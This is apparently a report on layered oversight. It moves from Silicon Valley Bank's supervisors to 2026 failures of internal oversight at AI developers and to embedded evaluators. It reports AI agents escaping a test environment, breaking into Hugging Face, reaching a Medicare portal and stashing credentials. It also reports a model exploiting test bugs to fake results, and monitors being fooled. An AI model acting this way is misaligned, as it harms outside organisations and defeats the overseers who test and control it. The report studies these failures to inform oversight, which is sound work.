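| May 2022 | Supervisors find serious weaknesses in SVB's board, risk management and internal audit |
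| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly fails its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding about interest rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
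| 10 March 2023 | California's banking regulator closes SVB |
| 12 March 2023 | The federal government guarantees all deposits |

SVB's trouble began inside the bank, which had put deposits that customers could withdraw at any time into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began withdrawing more money. SVB had breached its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges against rising rates. Executives' pay depended on short-term results, and the board did not get a proper account of the bank's cash problems until November.

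The number of Fed supervisory staff, who should have caught these mistakes, fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the assets of American banks rose by 37 per cent. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. In 2018 the Fed had raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. SVB came under closer supervision in February 2021, and a larger team was to replace the eight or so people who had covered it. The Fed approved 20 posts but had filled only 15 by December 2022. It concluded that resources seemed to have been insufficient, possibly because other demands, such as cybersecurity, had taken them.

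Overload explains the early neglect of SVB better than the slow response that followed. The new team found many problems, and SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The team considered downgrading the bank in late 2021, but it and other Fed staff decided they lacked enough support, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Fed staff also spent more than seven months writing an enforcement document that would have committed SVB to specific fixes, and it was still a draft when the bank closed.

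Supervisors may also have spent some of their effort on the wrong problems. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that they had concentrated on compliance processes, governance and immaterial risks at the expense of the bank's financial safety. The list of open findings partly supports this. Fifteen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, six the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and one interest rates. In 2020 and 2021, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but mentioned them only as advice.

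There are also signs of a shared cause, because the bank and its supervisors made some of the same mistakes. When SVB failed its own withdrawal tests, both called the shortfall "operational", although it broke a federal rule. The bank also looked secure on a standard measure of stable funding, because that measure counted large uninsured deposits as dependable.

The Fed has since commissioned a consultancy, Starling Advisory Group, to review the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, had wanted an outside review since 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Bowman (2026) presented the first results on 18 September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank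 failure* reports that Starling concluded that Fed staff knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling attributed the delay in acting largely to a culture in which staff were afraid to act unless they were certain of being right.

The consultants did not blame the looser rules of 2018, but Barr's review had said that those rules and a change in supervisory policy made supervision less effective. Officials with different views on regulation commissioned the two reviews, so neither should settle whether the 2018 rules weakened supervision. The reviews largely agree that supervisors found serious problems but took too long to make the bank fix them. A shortage of hours alone is unlikely to explain that delay.

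The depositors then acted much faster than the supervisors had. About 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to watch the bank. But supervisors' ratings and findings are confidential, so customers could not see the 31 open problems. They did see the announcement of 8 March. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were on course to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, together about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, a large bank that failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days.

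Customers who withdraw their money are exercising a form of stakeholder oversight, which can force a bank to change course when supervisors have been slow. At SVB, the run lasted two days and left no time to change course. An enforcement process that took months could not respond in that time, however many people worked on it. The CASCADE model can't represent this because it leaves out the time between failures. At the speed the supervisors were working, five extra weeks would not have been enough to finish the enforcement document, but they might have allowed SVB to raise capital or find a buyer.

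SVB closed on a Friday, and the federal government had the weekend to take the last step. On Sunday, the Treasury, Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised in *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) that all depositors would have access to their money the next morning. The FDIC normally insures deposits up to $250,000. WilmerHale's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* (2023) explains that the agencies used an exception for threats to the whole financial system, which allows the insurance fund to cover larger deposits. They did the same for customers of Signature Bank. Under the rules before 2019, SVB would have had to prepare a plan for its own orderly closure.

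SVB's failure comes closer to a cascade through several layers than anything in the five studies. Weak checks inside the bank left problems for supervisors to catch. The supervisors responded slowly, which left the problem to depositors, and when they ran, the government stepped in to protect everyone's money. But only the supervisors show signs of the overload described earlier, and overload would explain only part of their failure. The guarantee may also have made depositors less careful in future, since customers who expect the government to rescue them have less reason to ask whether their bank is safe.

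### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these results measure misconduct or risk, and only the bank records give much evidence of how busy the overseers were. Heese and colleagues counted penalties, Dyck and colleagues counted frauds, and Johnson counted violations and injuries. An increase in any of these could mean that an overseer was overloaded, that the overseer wasn't looking, or that companies had become bolder.

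The record of how Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent their hours and what they decided is unusually detailed, but it exists because the bank failed. Other banks may have had equally weak controls and equally stretched supervisors, and survived because their customers stayed calm. The Fed says in its review that it is difficult to work out from a single event how much each cause contributed.

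All of these industries also have long-established rules about what counts as a violation. An inspector can measure whether a machine has a guard, and an accountant can compare a company's reported profit with its real one. That is why Heese and colleagues could draw on thousands of penalties, and why Dyck and colleagues could recognise a fraud years after it began. An AI developer that skips a safety test on an unreleased model may be breaking no law. In that case, no agency would fine the developer, and no database of violations would record the missing test.

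## When an AI company's own oversight fails

Most evidence about AI developers' internal oversight comes from failures that became public, because developers do not disclose which tests they skipped or which alerts they ignored. Two failures in 2026 are unusually well documented. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The records of both cases show who did the work that OpenAI had left undone and how long they took to start.

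### What only the company can do

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) checks its own conduct through its board, safety framework, safety staff and internal audit. Outsiders can repeat some of this work later, but they cannot watch a model throughout its training or stop a bad test within minutes. The company also holds the logs of what its models did, so people affected by the models may depend on the company for a warning.

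### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

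The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of how well the board could spot a dangerous model, but it does show that the board could not uphold the dismissal, its strongest power, when employees and investors opposed it. Stakeholders overruled the company's own board, so the case fits neither overload nor reliance.

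In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which made it easier to raise money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change in court but accepted it on conditions. On safety questions, directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits, and a Safety and Security Committee can order precautions up to halting a release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement that requires such a committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Politico's reporting.

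Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal. They argued that it failed to protect the nonprofit's mission or charitable assets, and cited new evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

On paper, the restructuring strengthened OpenAI's internal oversight because a state could now enforce some of the company's promises. It also made the state depend on a committee inside the company, though nothing public shows that this dependence became reliance, with Bonta's office checking less as a result. A more practical weakness was that the committee's clearest power was over releases, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the worst incident of 2026.

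### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

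Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind one company while its rivals raced ahead. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he worried that without a fixed threshold, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

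Anthropic's earlier promise was never as firm as a law, because the company could rewrite it by itself, but outsiders could check it fairly easily by asking whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether training had stopped. Under the new rule, they would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which would require knowing about its rivals' unreleased models. The change therefore makes work harder for evaluators and journalists, even though no accident has happened. Anthropic's reasoning also supports the idea of a shared cause, because the competition that led it to loosen its policy affects every other developer too.

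### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models at full strength. Agents running mainly on an internal research model escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

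OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that models were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They repaired the service, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

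The leaders responding to the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. The company had the evidence it needed, but that evidence did not reach anyone who would act on it.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI had also left out of its research the instructions and controls it gives to models in ChatGPT, which it found could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

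Without those protections, much depended on the test environment's containment. This looks like the pattern Rasmussen described, in which people relax one protection because another seems to be working. However, OpenAI has not explained its choice in those terms, and it had removed some of the safeguards to get an accurate measurement.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on the company's network. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

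People disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves for this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its timeline, OpenAI gives more weight to its own alert of 19 July. In both accounts, no one could connect the attack to its source until the two companies compared their evidence.

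### Who took up the work

Hugging Face repaired its own systems and published a reconstruction of the attack on 29 July. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found the reconstruction notably more technical than the report OpenAI published four weeks later. By 24 July, AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI answered that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it. In its August summary of what went wrong, the company described the work of staff and security leaders but did not mention the committee.

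OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

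OpenAI excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training from the investigators' remit. The investigators could explain in detail why hundreds of agents had joined an attack, but nobody had asked them to find out why the warning in May went no further or why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. Those two questions matter most for a study of oversight. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, with access to the models involved and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

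State officials became involved about three weeks after the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, ordered OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion. They had limited information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as released, but OpenAI had kept it for internal research.

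US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios. Later that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. If so, the disclosure cannot have caused the investigation, though it may have given investigators more to examine.

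California went furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, issued a subpoena later that month and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled consumers about how safely it tested its models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed reports and notified the organisations affected, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations.

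The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If a court counted each of 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. That order would probably matter more than the fine, because it would let a judge enforce duties that OpenAI's own staff had neglected.

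### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gathering data on Australian public health got into a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not notice at the time, and the Australian authorities learned of the access only when the company told them. Documents that became public on 23 November show that OpenAI had noted the access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least 29 days after the company knew of it.

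The company sent its email to a mailbox that the agency's staff checked once a day, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the incident did not come up.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports that he said staff had treated the access as a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The email described a security vulnerability that OpenAI had found while reviewing its models' activity, so someone at the agency could easily have taken it for a routine bug report.

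OpenAI made much the same mistake with Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as misalignment, meaning that models were pursuing their tasks in ways nobody had intended. The label affects the response, because security staff who find a hole normally close it and let work resume, as happened after the July crash. If the model itself is the problem, it may find another hole once work resumes.

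The harm in Australia seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor. But the government had few ways to respond. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator and mandatory incident reporting. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

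OpenAI improved its own checks in response to the pressure. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and notifies affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours.

In the table below, times for Hugging Face run from 13 July, when the intrusion ended, and times for Medicare run from 18 June.

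| Incident | What failed at OpenAI | Who took up the work | After how long | With what powers | What stayed undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Monitoring during the tests | Hugging Face | 3 days to public disclosure | Control of its own systems | Stopping the agents at their source |
| Hugging Face | Spotting and explaining the agents' behaviour | METR and Redwood | 16 days to arrive, 44 to report | Whatever access OpenAI allowed | Finding out why staff did not act on the warnings |
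| Hugging Face | Acting on early warnings | California's attorney general | About two months to a formal investigation, four to a lawsuit | Subpoena and lawsuit | Getting full answers about other incidents, and a court ruling |
| Medicare | Noticing the access | Nobody outside | OpenAI noted it by day 55 | None | Any response during those weeks |
| Medicare | Warning the government promptly | Parliamentary committee | 110 days | Public questioning | A legal duty to report, planned for 2027 |
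| Medicare | Keeping the agent within bounds | Australian government | About five months to accept reforms | New legislation | Any penalty for this incident |

The organizations that acted fastest had the least power over OpenAI. Hugging Face could protect itself within days but could not switch off the agents. California could ask a court to change how OpenAI works, but it took four months to file the case.

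### When internal checks held

Some of OpenAI's internal oversight worked. On 20 July, the day its investigators connected their agents to Hugging Face, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) about a different model that it had trained for very long tasks. Staff using that model internally saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to build new tests. Another group at OpenAI saw unexpected behaviour the same summer but carried on.

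OpenAI also gave up research time after the Hugging Face attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It wrote that this came at significant cost. It also moved staff to security and safety work.

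OpenAI also wrote new rules. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff broke the rule within a month of its publication.

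OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers and code. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced the decision to the events of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

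The Astra decision is the best evidence that corporate oversight can work. The company's own tests found a problem in a commercial product close to release, and managers gave up the launch. Together with the July incident, the decision suggests that OpenAI checked models more carefully when they were about to reach customers than when they were running in its own laboratory. That would make sense if the company thought of customers as the people at risk, but Hugging Face was not a customer of the model that attacked it.

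Anthropic also paused some of its work, only months after dropping its promise to pause. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without a pledge, but it then decides for itself when the danger is serious enough, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it restarted too soon.

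Most of these pauses followed incidents that outsiders already knew about or would soon learn of. The Astra decision and the pause of the long-task model are therefore better evidence of how a company behaves when nobody is watching, but both are known mainly from the company's own account or from unnamed sources.

### Transfer, but little sign of overload

In both incidents, work moved from a company to other overseers. Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The attack led to a security investigation at Hugging Face, an inquiry by METR and Redwood, demands from 15 states, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit. In the example with 100 problems, each problem the first layer missed became a single case for the next layer, but one missed warning at OpenAI created several cases at once, many about the same events and documents.

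METR's account of its own work describes the closest thing to overload. Its three investigators received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' activity, more than 70 per person for each day on site. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they warn that their data left out some of the relevant activity. Here a company's failure produced more material than outsiders could examine closely. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, they stand by their conclusions, and there is no evidence that METR neglected another developer in the meantime.

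The other overseers were held up mostly by a lack of information or legal power. Bonta complains that OpenAI will not answer his questions, and extra staff would not fix that. Australia's police had no crime to investigate. At Services Australia, staff check a mailbox once a day, which could cause some delay even if it received very few messages. None of these bodies has published figures showing whether other cases waited longer because of OpenAI, or whether somebody else then had to deal with problems they missed, so there is no good evidence of a cascade.

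Some overseers became more active. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government services, and a representative told the parliamentary committee that it had found none. In California, Bonta sued OpenAI even though the state benefits from the AI industry's growth, which suggests that a shared interest in the industry's success doesn't disable every layer of oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

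More of the oversight work may not have shifted to anyone. In September, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode. Later that month, OpenAI published rules for reporting such incidents. Yet California alleges that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public by mid-November. If those figures are right, the press, other developers and most regulators had no chance to examine at least 53 of them.

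## When evaluators, employees and investors can check less

Evaluators, investors and journalists can check only the information that reaches them, so their oversight can weaken even if they work as hard as before. There are also very few evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes how a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, went from being a quiet part of the industry to being central to its safety plans within about two months.

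### What a handful of evaluators can test

METR had trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its usual yardstick is the time horizon, which is the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. But this model often exploited bugs in the tests instead of solving the problems. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it counted the cheating:

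| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Only the first estimate is below that limit, and its interval extends well above it. METR called none of the three estimates robust. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. To establish that a task takes a person 100 hours, someone has to spend about that long on it, or METR has to estimate the time.

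METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI. Because its own measurement had failed, it also had to rely on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and that the company monitored internal use extensively. It published this assessment on 26 June. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue, and the company's software for reading models' reasoning did not cover those tests. METR had warned that nobody can tell how well such monitoring works without deep access to internal systems. It had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said their review did not change its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust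 formal oversight.

METR had been allowed to see more a few months earlier, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. This lasted three weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

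METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR's assessment ended on 16 March, and its report came out 64 days later, on 19 May. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 53 days after the report came out. METR had no power to make any company act on its warning.

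Evaluators can also embarrass a company by criticising its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk.

METR does much of this work. Between March and November 2026 it published at least seven assessments of major developers or their models, most of them listed in its *Featured Research*. In Motter and Lai's simulated networks, losing one of the few heavily loaded nodes did the most damage, and METR may be such a node. It accepts no payment for the work but uses access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. Its workload is a weak point, but that doesn't prove it is overloaded. It has been hiring, and nobody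 has published a list of assessments it turned down for lack of staff.

### When the tests did the damage

An added protection can create a new way for a system to fail, as Sagan warned about guards at nuclear sites. This happened in 2026 with cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and elsewhere.

Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July in which Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have had no connection to it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. There were also cases involving Meta and Google models in tests by the contractor Irregular. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its outside testing partners had themselves found model activity beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI blamed a combination of test settings, controls and more capable models.

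Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. This made another breach less likely, but for several weeks Anthropic's staff had to judge one of its models' most dangerous abilities with less outside scrutiny. A government testing institute could have taken over some of the work, but only if it had the company's models and a safer environment to test them in. Otherwise, any dangerous ability that Anthropic's staff missed would be left for its potential targets to discover.

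The load therefore moved from the outside evaluators back to the company, the reverse of what happened after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's decision was still sensible, since an evaluation that breaks into other people's computers is worse than a late one. The harm from the missing tests is hard to measure because those tests would have shown what everyone else overlooked.

### From a promise to an office pass

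Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the danger in the Hugging Face attack arose during development, well before the model was finished. Better tests of finished models would therefore not have prevented it. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, argues that evaluators need to be inside the company and see what its employees see.

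On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to arrange this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, in a voluntary accord at the White House, leading AI companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward fit because Anthropic will pay it for the work and the two already run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody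 should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could survive losing Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

METR's arrangement is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing the removed text.

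Three weeks later METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The assessment worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Oversight is supposed to pass from evaluators to the state in this way, with evaluators publishing findings that the state can act on.

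In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people were not enough. He said that employee-level access means having as many documents to review as an employee does, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell sells security services, so he may have an interest in more testing, but his comparison with banks is a good one. More people might not be enough either, since even the larger team at Silicon Valley Bank couldn't get the bank to fix its problems in time.

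OpenAI named its own evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The main terms of the arrangements at the two developers are as follows:

| Evaluator | Staff or time | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data or model design |
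| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
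| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | That run only, until both agree on a second assessment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's six people will work about 24 person-months, far more than METR had for its Hugging Face investigation. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic had listed that check among the purposes of embedded evaluators. The model that attacked Hugging Face was internal-only, so Transluce could not tell the public what it found in a similar model.

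Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each further request. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no investigation is truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what is under investigation. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

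A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, which would leave an evaluator with its expertise but without most of its evidence. This possibility may influence evaluators even if no company threatens to withdraw access. Transluce, for example, hopes for broader access in early 2027 and has not settled the details. An evaluator hoping to be invited back has a reason to be tactful in its first report, though no one has shown that any of these evaluators has softened a finding.

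Some of the terms discourage OpenAI from interfering. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and take no payment. Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Apollo had reportedly begun to use that right by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the narrowed scope might leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users. Publicizing a refusal cannot reverse it. If Transluce disputes a decision and OpenAI's executives don't resolve the dispute, the complaint goes to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the unredacted report. California's agreement with OpenAI also depends on such a committee, so a weak one could fail both the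 evaluators and the state.

### What employees can tell them

Limits on talking to employees may be the most damaging of these terms. An employee outside the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

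A little arithmetic suggests how much a tip is worth. Suppose that a share *f* of all transcripts of agents' activity shows a serious incident, and that evaluators read *n* of them at random and recognise an incident whenever they see one. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If one transcript in 10,000 shows an incident, an evaluator who reads 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and must read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If an employee can point the evaluator to a batch in which one transcript in 20 shows the problem, reading 60 gives the same 95 per cent chance with 99.8 per cent less reading.

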